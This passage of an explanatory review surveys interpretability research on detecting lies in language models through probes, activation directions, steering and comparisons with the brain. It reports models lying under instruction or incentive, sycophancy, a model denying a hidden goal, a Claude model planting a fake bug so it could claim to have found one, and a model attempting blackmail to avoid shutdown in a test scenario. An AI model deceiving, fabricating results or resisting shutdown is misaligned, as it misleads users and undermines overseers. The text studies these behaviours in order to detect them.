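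If switching off some heads stopped the deception, researchers would still need to test the model on honest tasks that make similar demands. It could play a game in which everyone knows that "yes" means "no", write dialogue for a dishonest character, or give a plausible wrong option for a quiz. If the model needed those heads for both kinds of lie but for none of these tasks, that would be good evidence of a dedicated mechanism. The evidence would be stronger still if there were a double dissociation, meaning that the model also needed other heads for the honest tasks but not for lying.

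## Reading lying from a model's activations

A model might have no part that it uses only for lying and still process lies in a recognizable way. Each head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, this list has 8,192 numbers at every position in the text. If lying raised a thousand of them slightly and lowered another thousand, no single number would reveal a lie, and switching off any one head might change very little. But the combined change could be consistent enough to recognize. Researchers call this combined change a direction, because they treat the list of numbers as a point in space and the change as an arrow from one point to another.

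### Finding a direction

The simplest method is to record a model's activations during lies and during honest answers, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, write this as

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average when the behavior is present, μ⁻ is the average when it is absent, and θ is the direction. A probe then scores a new answer with activations x by computing θ · x, multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results.

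Suppose a model had only two activation values. Two honest answers produce (1, 5) and (5, 1), and two lies produce (3, 7) and (7, 3). The averages are (3, 3) for honest answers and (5, 5) for lies, so the direction is the difference, (2, 2). Neither value identifies lies by itself, since each is 5 in one honest answer and 3 in one lie. But multiplying each value by 2 and adding the results gives a score of 12 for both honest answers and 20 for both lies. With a cutoff of 16, halfway between those scores, the probe would classify a new answer at (4, 3), which scores 14, as honest, and one at (6, 4), which scores 20, as a lie.

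Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to separate the two sets as well as possible. It can give more weight to values that are otherwise steady and little to noisy ones, so it often finds a somewhat different direction from the same data.

### Counting directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the last position to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, two of which DeepSeek had trained further in reasoning.

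Probes did no better than guessing on the smallest models. They were 70 to 80 percent accurate on the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and over 90 percent accurate on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model, and then fell slightly.

Some of the difference between small and large models may come from the arguments they generated. Smaller models were worse at arguing for a wrong answer when prompted to, and they may have been unable to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Boxo and colleagues also acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not produce true deception, which is similar to Kanwisher's concern about instructed lies.

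The researchers next asked how many directions carried this information. They used iterative nullspace projection, which removes the direction a probe has found from all the recorded activations, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until the probes can only guess. The formula for removing a direction w from an activation x is the same as Lee and colleagues' formula for brain scans with λ set to 1:

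x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

In the two-value example, w is (2, 2) and w · w is 8. The honest answer at (1, 5) has a score of 12, so the formula subtracts 12/8 of w, or (3, 3), and leaves (−2, 2). The lie at (3, 7) has a score of 20, so the formula subtracts (5, 5) and also leaves (−2, 2). The two answers are now identical, so a new probe could not be used to tell them apart.

Real models took many more rounds. Boxo and colleagues found about 20 informative directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model.

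One process can produce more than one direction, so the larger models need not have nearly 100 mechanisms for deception. Suppose one process raises both values by 2 during every lie, but the second value is so noisy that the probe uses only the first. The probe's direction is then (1, 0). Removing that direction erases the first value but leaves the second, which is still 2 higher on average during lies. The next probe detects it, so the researchers count two directions for one process. Larger models have more values at each position and so more room for redundant copies. Arguments for wrong answers may also differ from sound ones in wording or apparent confidence, and each difference could add directions unrelated to an intention to deceive.

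### Directions that turn

Researchers can also follow a direction from one layer to the next. *Representations in Motion* follows the direction between true and false statements, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The researchers measured this direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the model answered honestly and when it followed an instruction to lie. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

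In the layers where true and false statements first separated, the directions separating them in the honest and lying conditions were roughly parallel. From about layer 9, the lying direction turned away from the honest one, and by the later layers it pointed almost the opposite way. This fits the two-step process that Campbell and colleagues had suggested based on their probes, in which the model first works out whether a statement is true and then reverses the result.

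The researchers then looked for the same pattern in an honest task. Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model must say which side it is on from Bob's point of view. The direction between left and right also turned as the model switched from Alice's perspective to Bob's. They measured each turn as the largest drop in cosine similarity between an early layer and a late one, so a complete reversal would score 2. The average was 1.45 for lying and 1.40 for the plant task, so the turn is not specific to lying.

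The evidence for sycophancy is weaker. The average turn was 1.16 when the model agreed with a user's false belief, but turns of that size were common when the researchers shuffled the "true" and "false" labels at random (p = 0.632). Because the measure uses the largest drop, even meaningless directions can appear to turn a long way. The researchers also included honest mistakes as a control and expected no turn. The average turn for these was only 0.88, but it passed the same statistical test.

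To find the heads involved, the researchers copied average activations from lying runs into honest runs. Most heads had little effect individually. The few that mattered were mostly in layers 13 to 15, within the range Huan and colleagues found critical in the same model. Patching the top heads together pushed the model toward lying and turned the direction, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either. The researchers point out that the lie and the turn may have a common cause, so this doesn't show that the turn produces the lie. They also patched heads only for lying and didn't test whether the same heads turn the left-right direction. If they do, that would suggest they help the model transform many kinds of answer.

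### From one kind of deception to another

A direction that captured lying in general should also work on kinds of deception absent from the probe's training data. Bajwa and Poesio tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training five probes on 306 true facts. A system prompt, which gives the model its general instructions, described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The researchers then supplied only the beginning of a fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and stopped before the model could complete it truthfully or falsely. These words were the same in both conditions, and the probes used only the activations from them.

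A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. On new facts from the same set, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000. On AI Liar, a small set of scenarios in which an assistant has a goal that rewards deception, the highest AUROC was 0.992. On Roleplaying, where the model plays characters with a reason to lie, no probe exceeded 0.706. With a cutoff that flagged only 1 percent of honest role-play answers, the best-scoring probe would catch about 8 percent of the deceptive ones.

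Model size may matter. Bajwa and Poesio borrowed their training method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model.

Probes also transfer partly between instructed lies and lies that serve a goal. *Representations in Motion* includes scenarios such as a legal assistant that earns a reward if its client chooses an unnecessarily expensive service. The researchers trained classifiers to sort answers into three groups by how their activations changed across layers, a task on which guessing would be 33 percent accurate. A classifier trained on instructed lies was 68 percent accurate in the goal-driven scenarios, and one trained on those scenarios was 76 percent accurate on instructed lies.

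In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found stronger transfer in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive (instructed deception), while others only gave it an incentive to (spontaneous deception). Probes trained on instructed deception were 89 percent accurate on spontaneous deception, and those trained on spontaneous deception were 98 percent accurate on instructed deception, where guessing would give 50 percent. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that detects them can also detect the more obvious traces of instructed deception. In both studies, probes trained on uninstructed examples transferred better, which is a reason to doubt how well probes trained only on instructed lies would work in practice.

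Luikham also compared fabrication (making something up) with omission (leaving out a relevant fact). The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. At 0.52, the two directions overlap considerably but are still about 60 degrees apart. A probe trained on instructed examples to classify the type of deception correctly identified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions, although it recognized almost all the honest answers.

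Sycophancy seems to be more of an exception. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional stories. The probes transferred well among these five kinds and to most existing tests of honesty. But they scored only about 0.55 when Llama-3.3-70B changed a correct answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Chat training may be partly responsible, since similar probes transferred better to sycophancy in the version of the model without chat training.

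A single probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that models' activations contain some directions that work across many kinds of truthfulness and others that work for only one. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked well for one kind and barely worked for the rest.

A single direction can detect several kinds of lie even if they don't share a process. Suppose factual lies raise only the first of two activation values and sycophantic lies raise only the second. A probe with the direction (1, 1) would detect both. Detecting kinds of deception that were absent from the training data is therefore better evidence of a shared process than detecting kinds that were in it.

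Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that developers should choose probes for the kinds of deception they are worried about. They tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma-2-9B. A standard probe scored 0.689 on average, and the best all-purpose probe scored 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results, so the figure is optimistic.

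### What the probe may be reading

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes to see what affected performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation, while the choice of layer and the choice of training facts each explained less than 3 percent. A probe's score may therefore depend heavily on the instruction it learned from.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why this is hard to rule out. Many probes learn from the label "the instruction was deceptive", which researchers then treat as if it meant "the model lied". If the two instructions are equally common, these labels agree at a rate of

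½ [(1 − h) + d]

where h is how often the model lies when told to be honest, and d is how often it lies when told to deceive. If the model always obeys, h is 0, d is 1 and the labels agree every time, so the data cannot show which one the probe has learned. If the model lied in only 60 percent of the cases where it was told to, the labels would agree 80 percent of the time. Researchers could then use the other 20 percent to tell the two apart.

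*Representations in Motion* includes cases like these, where the model answered truthfully despite an instruction to lie. These answers still looked like lies along the direction that separated honest from lying runs, so that direction seems to track the instruction or the general context. A second direction tracked whether the model had actually lied.

A probe that works on new topics may still be detecting something other than lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every prompt for a lie invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe could have separated the answers equally well by detecting the game.

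Personas cause a similar problem for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The models gave false answers in character and true ones as ordinary assistants, so a probe could have separated the answers by detecting the character. When the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed.

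They also built three tests in which the false answer was the more likely continuation, matched the character's beliefs, or followed an instruction better than the true one. In one case, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", followed it. Every earlier probe failed at least one test, but a new linear probe trained on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

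von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statements as lies if they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. By the definition used here, many of these statements are not lies, because someone who asks for a flat-earther's opinion isn't being misled. A probe that flags them may be useful for catching misinformation, but it detects falsehood rather than deception.

A better control keeps the answer and as much of the scenario as possible the same. In one AI Liar pair, a salesperson AI tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt isn't made of cotton. This is true in one version and false in the other, so the probe can't separate them by the wording of the answer. But the deceptive version also promises a reward for making the sale. A closer comparison would offer the reward in both versions and change only the fabric.

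In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that gave identical denials of having a particular hidden goal, though only one had been trained to have it. A probe trained on a large and varied collection of other conversations distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials. The text alone could not have revealed the difference, but the two models' separate training might have changed their activations in ways unrelated to lying. The probe was also a small neural network that combined information from several layers and positions, so its success doesn't show that a single direction is enough to detect lying.

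### Reading and steering

Even a well-controlled probe can only show that a model's activations contain information about lying. To test whether a direction in those activations affects the model's behavior, researchers use it to steer the model, as Huan and colleagues did.

When Bajwa and Poesio steered a model with a deception direction as it read an honest conversation, it often became more likely to judge that the assistant in the conversation had been deceptive. But steering the model as it wrote its own answers hardly changed how deceptive another model rated them. These ratings came from only 24 answers at each setting, and the researchers did not check them against human ratings.

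Luikham found much larger effects. Adding a direction from instructed lies raised the average fabrication score in spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it turned 97 percent of the spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35 percent for random directions, although there were few fabrications to test. The most effective directions came from the last position in the prompt. Yet probes at that position could barely predict spontaneous deception, with 53 percent accuracy.

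Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with directions they had found for truthfulness, one general and several specialized, and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. Most of the specialized directions strengthened this preference slightly, but the general direction weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specialized ones, which would make it useful for detecting falsehoods even if the model doesn't use it to produce its answers.

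## How far the brain is a guide to language models

People seem to lie using abilities they also use for honest purposes, so language models may do the same. The brain is a fairly good guide to which abilities a model needs in order to lie, but a much poorer guide to how those abilities are arranged inside the model or whether developers could remove lying without affecting anything else.

### The argument from the brain

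The argument goes like this:

1. To lie, a speaker needs some grasp of the truth, control over the answer and a model of the listener.
2. Each of these abilities also serves honest work.
3. A speaker who has all of them can lie by combining them.
4. A speaker therefore need not develop a separate part for lying.
5. A speaker uses the same parts for an ability when lying as when being honest.
6. Removing the parts that lying uses would therefore harm honest abilities.

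A liar needs some grasp of the truth, since a false answer is otherwise only a mistake, and control over the answer, since the truth would otherwise come out. These requirements come from the task itself, so they should hold for language models as well as people. The need to model the listener is less strict. Young children may not do so in their first lies, and a language model told to name the wrong capital may not have to predict how the user will react.

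A model needs the same abilities for honest work as for lying. To tutor a student in algebra, it has to have the answer, withhold it while the student tries, and work out what the student has misunderstood. Developers want models to do this well, so they can't easily prevent lying by leaving these abilities out.

The idea that a speaker can lie by combining honest abilities also seems to apply to language models. The best evidence for it in people is the experiment in which children started to lie after lessons about other minds. Researchers could run a similar test by training a model on honest questions about what people believe, then checking whether it lies more often when lying would benefit it.

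However, a system that doesn't need a separate part for a task may develop one anyway. A general system for recognizing objects could probably learn to recognize faces, yet the brain has areas that respond mostly to faces. As Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, artificial vision networks that learned to recognize both faces and objects split into two subnetworks, one for each, though nobody had designed them to.

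The claim that a speaker uses the same parts for lying and for honest work depends most on human biology. The evidence comes from brain scans, studies of patients and brain stimulation, and is incomplete even for people. Training could in principle give a model two copies of the same ability and lead it to use one mainly for lies. Only experiments on models can show whether that happens.

### A part that only selects lying

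Even if every step of the argument is right, a model could have a small part that selects lying and general parts that carry it out. For example, a model that answers questions in English or French might look up facts the same way for both languages and use a few attention heads to pick the language. Switching off those heads could stop it from answering in French without impairing its recall of facts. A few heads might likewise determine whether the model states the truth or avoids it.

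The argument from the brain counts against a part that carries out the whole process of lying, but not against one that only starts it. A part that only starts the process would still count as a lie center. The 12 attention heads that Huan's team switched off might be such a part, although they may also carry other instructions.

Pandey's results suggest that a selector for lying could be hard to isolate, because it could be a direction within heads that also do other work. When a model agrees with a user's opinion, where no answer is right or wrong, it uses the heads that sycophancy shares with honest evaluation, or heads in the same positions. Their output then lies along a direction at right angles to the one for factual errors. Switching off a whole head could therefore disturb both behaviors, while removing one direction from its output might disturb only one.

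### Where brains and models differ

| | Human brain | Language model | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Each point in a scan pools the activity of very many neurons | Researchers can read every unit | Scans could miss a small part that researchers might find in a model |
| Switching off | Damage is accidental and stimulation is imprecise | Researchers can switch off any unit and restore it | Researchers can test necessity much more cleanly in models |
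| Origin | Evolution, growth and experience, within limits on wiring and energy | Training on text and on preferred answers | Similar divisions may arise for different reasons |
| Motives | People want money, approval and a good opinion of themselves | No lasting motive that is known to match a person's | Findings about temptation and guilt carry over least |
| Design | Nobody can choose where an ability develops | Developers can choose which parameters a training example changes | A model could have a lie center because someone built one |

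If a small group of neurons triggered lies, its signal could easily be lost among those of its neighbors in a brain scan. The faint signal that Lee's team found after removing the effect of selfishness might have come from such a group, or from many other sources. In a language model, researchers can examine each unit separately. In *The LLM Language Network*, for example, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) could examine all 131,072 units at the outputs of the 32 layers in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

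An injured brain can also reorganize itself. Han and colleagues cite people who had a hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy and still developed close to normal mental abilities. A model's parameters stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so it cannot relearn what it has lost. It may still have other heads that already do the same job, as Llama-3.1-70B seemed to.

Brains and models also develop under different pressures. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Giving each kind of task its own neurons can save energy, because most neurons can then stay inactive most of the time. Training doesn't penalize a language model for having many active neurons, so if saving energy were the only reason for specialization, we would expect models to have little of it.

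People and language models probably differ most in their motives. People in the die-rolling experiment could take the money home, and some may have felt bad about cheating for it. A model that earns a commission in a test scenario gets nothing it can spend. It may exaggerate only because salespeople in its training text often do. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, an essay on the limits of reading deception from a model's internals, suggests that the most obvious way for a system to pursue a long-term goal requires something like a memory of past events, which lets it treat its past and future as its own. A system might instead reason about what future copies of itself will do. Either way, the link between people's dishonesty and their nucleus accumbens does little to help predict when a model will deceive.

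Developers can also influence where a model's abilities develop. Some models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Han and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained experts to specialize roughly as brain networks do. The model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer.

Developers could try to remove deception from a model by letting deceptive training examples change only a chosen set of parameters and then deleting those parameters. If this worked, the deleted parameters would have been a lie center that the developers built, so the result would reveal little about models trained in the ordinary way. The model might also still be able to lie after the deletion by combining abilities it uses to answer honestly.

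### Looking for brain networks in models

Some researchers have tested the comparison by running neuroscientists' experiments on language models. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a task called a localizer, in which people read sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences are taken to be the language areas. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long. They treated the units whose activation differed most between the two sets as each model's language units.

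The researchers then switched off the top 1 percent of these units in ten models and prompted them with "The quick brown fox". They printed the answers from five of the models, all of which were gibberish. With the same number of random units switched off instead, four of those five still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", and the fifth wrote something close. Switching off only the top 0.125 percent also reduced scores on language tests, with an effect size of 0.8 compared with 0.1 for random units.

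The researchers had less success with the abilities that matter more for lying. They looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. In people, this comparison identifies brain areas that also support working memory and cognitive control. They looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing ten stories about people with false beliefs to ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. They found evidence of specialized reasoning units in only three of ten models and of specialized theory-of-mind units in four.

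Damage to the models' language units also had broader effects than damage to the brain's language areas. People with damage confined to those areas can often still do arithmetic and work out what others are thinking. Researchers gave the models every task in words, and the damaged models could no longer do any of them.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, dispute the claim that these units form a language network. They argue that the localizer may have picked out outlier neurons, which have unusually extreme activations. Setting such neurons to zero could damage a model for reasons unrelated to language.

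A larger study also casts doubt on the localizers for reasoning and theory of mind. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They switched off the 1 percent of units that a localizer ranked highest, the 1 percent it ranked lowest, or a random 1 percent. Switching off the highest-ranked units did not reliably lower performance more than switching off the others. On one set of mathematics problems, switching off the lowest-ranked units lowered performance the most. Units from the arithmetic localizer also affected theory-of-mind scores more than units from the theory-of-mind localizer did.

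A localizer finds units that respond to a task, but the task may not depend on them. Localizers may work better for narrower abilities. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used one to find the units in seven models that respond most to 67 features of English grammar. They report in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that the models' performance depends on those units.

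Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored each neuron with a method called attribution patching:

score = (a − a′) × g

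Here a and a′ are the neuron's activations for the two versions, and g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation rises. If a neuron's activation is 2 for one version and 0.5 for the other, and g is 0.4, the score is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. The score estimates how much the model's preference would change if the researchers swapped in the other activation, so they can score every neuron without switching each one off.

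Researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and compared the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. Overlap averaged 12.9 percent between tasks of the same kind and 3.0 percent between tasks of different kinds. They then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons and measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks.

| Source of the neurons | Fall in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
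|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Less than 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

These results are good evidence that large models divide their work somewhat as brains do. When the language neurons were disrupted, the models made grammatical mistakes but could still largely reason, much like people with damaged language areas. The division was much less clear in GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, so shared vocabulary within each kind of task probably doesn't fully explain the division in the larger models. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not scanned people doing many of these tasks, so the match with brain networks is partly an assumption.

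The study partly supports the argument from the brain. Models tend to use some of the same neurons for tasks that call for similar abilities, so lying may share neurons with honest tasks that make similar demands. But the study also weakens any assumption that models are too uniform to develop specialized parts. Han and colleagues suggest that specialization keeps different kinds of processing from interfering with one another and lets a model learn one thing without damaging another. If so, a model that had to lie often while still giving accurate answers might benefit from handling the two separately.

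None of the 46 tasks involved lying. Researchers could add several kinds of lie and some equally demanding honest tasks, then check whether the lies share more neurons with one another than with the honest tasks.

### A global workspace

Other researchers have looked for similarities in how brains and language models make information available. According to global workspace theory, specialized systems do most of the brain's processing unconsciously, but some information enters a shared "workspace" that many of these systems can use. People can then report that information and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the company's research, gives the example of a deliberate plan about where to go shopping.

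In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = E [ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t) ]

where h(t) is the list of activations in that layer at position t, and h(final, t′) is the list in the final layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. E means that they averaged the result over many positions and a thousand prompts. By combining J with the step that turns final activations into words, they could list the words a model was poised to say even if it never said them.

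For example, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

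These patterns never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activations, but some tasks depended on them heavily. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each position, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. It did much worse on questions that required it to work out an unstated step, and it got almost none of them right under the strongest version of the intervention.

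Information in the brain's workspace circulates in loops, while a language model passes it forward through its layers. The theory also describes separate input systems in the brain that compete for access to the workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate ones in a language model. They did find that the model's interpretation of ambiguous words settled sharply on one meaning at about the depth where the workspace began, which resembles the sudden "ignition" that the theory predicts.

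In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey before publication. Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. Brain researchers therefore examined the comparison between brains and language models early, but their commentary is not a fully independent check on it.

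Some of the words appeared while models were deceiving. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one that it could claim to have found. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and "fake" appeared as it wrote that it would add the bug, before it had written anything that suggested deception.

But "fake" also appeared when the models weren't deceiving anyone. It appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that a tester had fabricated, and when Sonnet 4.5 read an artificial scenario in which an AI could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The word seems to indicate that something is fake, regardless of who faked it.

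Removing such a pattern can also make behavior worse. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and other words related to testing. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change and 13 of 180 after it, apparently because it was less likely to recognize the scenario as a test. A developer who removed "fake" to prevent fabrication might therefore encourage other misconduct.

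The workspace is the closest thing in these models to the general mental resources people use to lie. If a model uses it to plan an unfamiliar deception, suppressing it would also damage honest reasoning, as the argument from the brain predicts. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic thinking passes through the workspace. A model might carry out a well-practiced deception automatically, just as it can continue a Spanish text in Spanish after researchers replace the workspace pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

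### The Donkey Kong transistor

Researchers who can switch off any part of a system may still not understand what the part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely. The Apple I used this processor, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors.

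"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled the transistors in a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 or so affected only one or two of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistakenly conclude that some of these transistors were dedicated to Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

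Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers, and some games need a particular operation that others don't. A fourth game might also need the supposed Donkey Kong transistor.

A component is more likely to look specific to lying when researchers test only a few honest tasks. Suppose a model needs some component for lying and also for one in five honest tasks, chosen at random. If researchers test two honest tasks, there is a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither needs the component, so it will probably look specific to lying. With 20 honest tasks, the chance that none needs it falls to about 1 percent (0.8²⁰). Real tasks are not random, though, so the choice of tasks matters as well as the number.

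Neuroscientists have the same problem with patients, who can complete only a limited number of tests. Researchers who study language models have less excuse, because they can run thousands of tasks. They might avoid the mistake by using many different tasks, as Han and colleagues did with 46.

Jonas and Kording also argue that their experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Lying, like running a game, involves many operations, so it may be easier to find the parts of a model that hold back an answer or keep track of what a user knows than to find a part that produces lies.

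### Does deception match any mechanism?

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises a more basic difficulty. Calling something deception describes it in terms of beliefs and intentions, but researchers who look inside a model find the steps by which it turns one set of numbers into another. The essay argues that nobody knows how to get from one kind of description to the other.

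In the simplest case, each intention would match one internal variable. Researchers have found a direction in some models that reliably makes them refuse a request, so they can tell from a single measurement that the model has decided to refuse. Deception may instead be a combination of simpler states, each with its own mechanism. A model could also represent the same thing in several overlapping ways, which might be one reason Boxo's team found so many directions.

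A language model may not even have a particular mechanism for lying. The essay gives the example of a chess program that compares moves by searching through possible games. The information that one move is better than another comes from the whole search, and no single part of the program contains it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described the mistake of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is, when the university is the way all of these are organized. Someone who had found the parts of a model that recall facts, hold back answers and predict a user's beliefs might make the same mistake by asking which part does the lying.

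The essay recommends breaking deception into simpler abilities and studying each separately. These include modelling the world, the self and the user, pursuing long-term goals, and hiding one's reasoning. Researchers have already made progress on human deception in much the same way, by studying executive control, mentalizing and reward.

It also suggests a way to separate deception from falsehood. A model trained to always say that the sky is green is not strategically deceptive, because its answer doesn't depend on what it expects anyone to believe. Researchers could therefore change what a listener knows and see whether the model's false statements change too. A salesperson AI that hides a car's faulty brakes from most buyers, but mentions them to a buyer who has already seen a mechanic's report, is doing more than repeating a falsehood.

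One reader commented that the essay goes too far, because researchers can already detect some cases where a model's statement conflicts with its internal assessment, without a general theory of intentions. Even the chess program recognizes good moves by some procedure, however hard it is to describe. At worst, the mechanism of deception would be the entire network, and narrowing it to half the network would already be progress.

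The reply is right that partial methods can be useful. The essay's defenders agreed that some intentions may match a simple mechanism and said they mainly wanted to discourage plans that assume all of them do. One added that researchers may be able to train a probe to detect bad behavior without solving the larger problem. But the researchers would still have to decide which training examples were lies, which requires some way to judge what the model believed.
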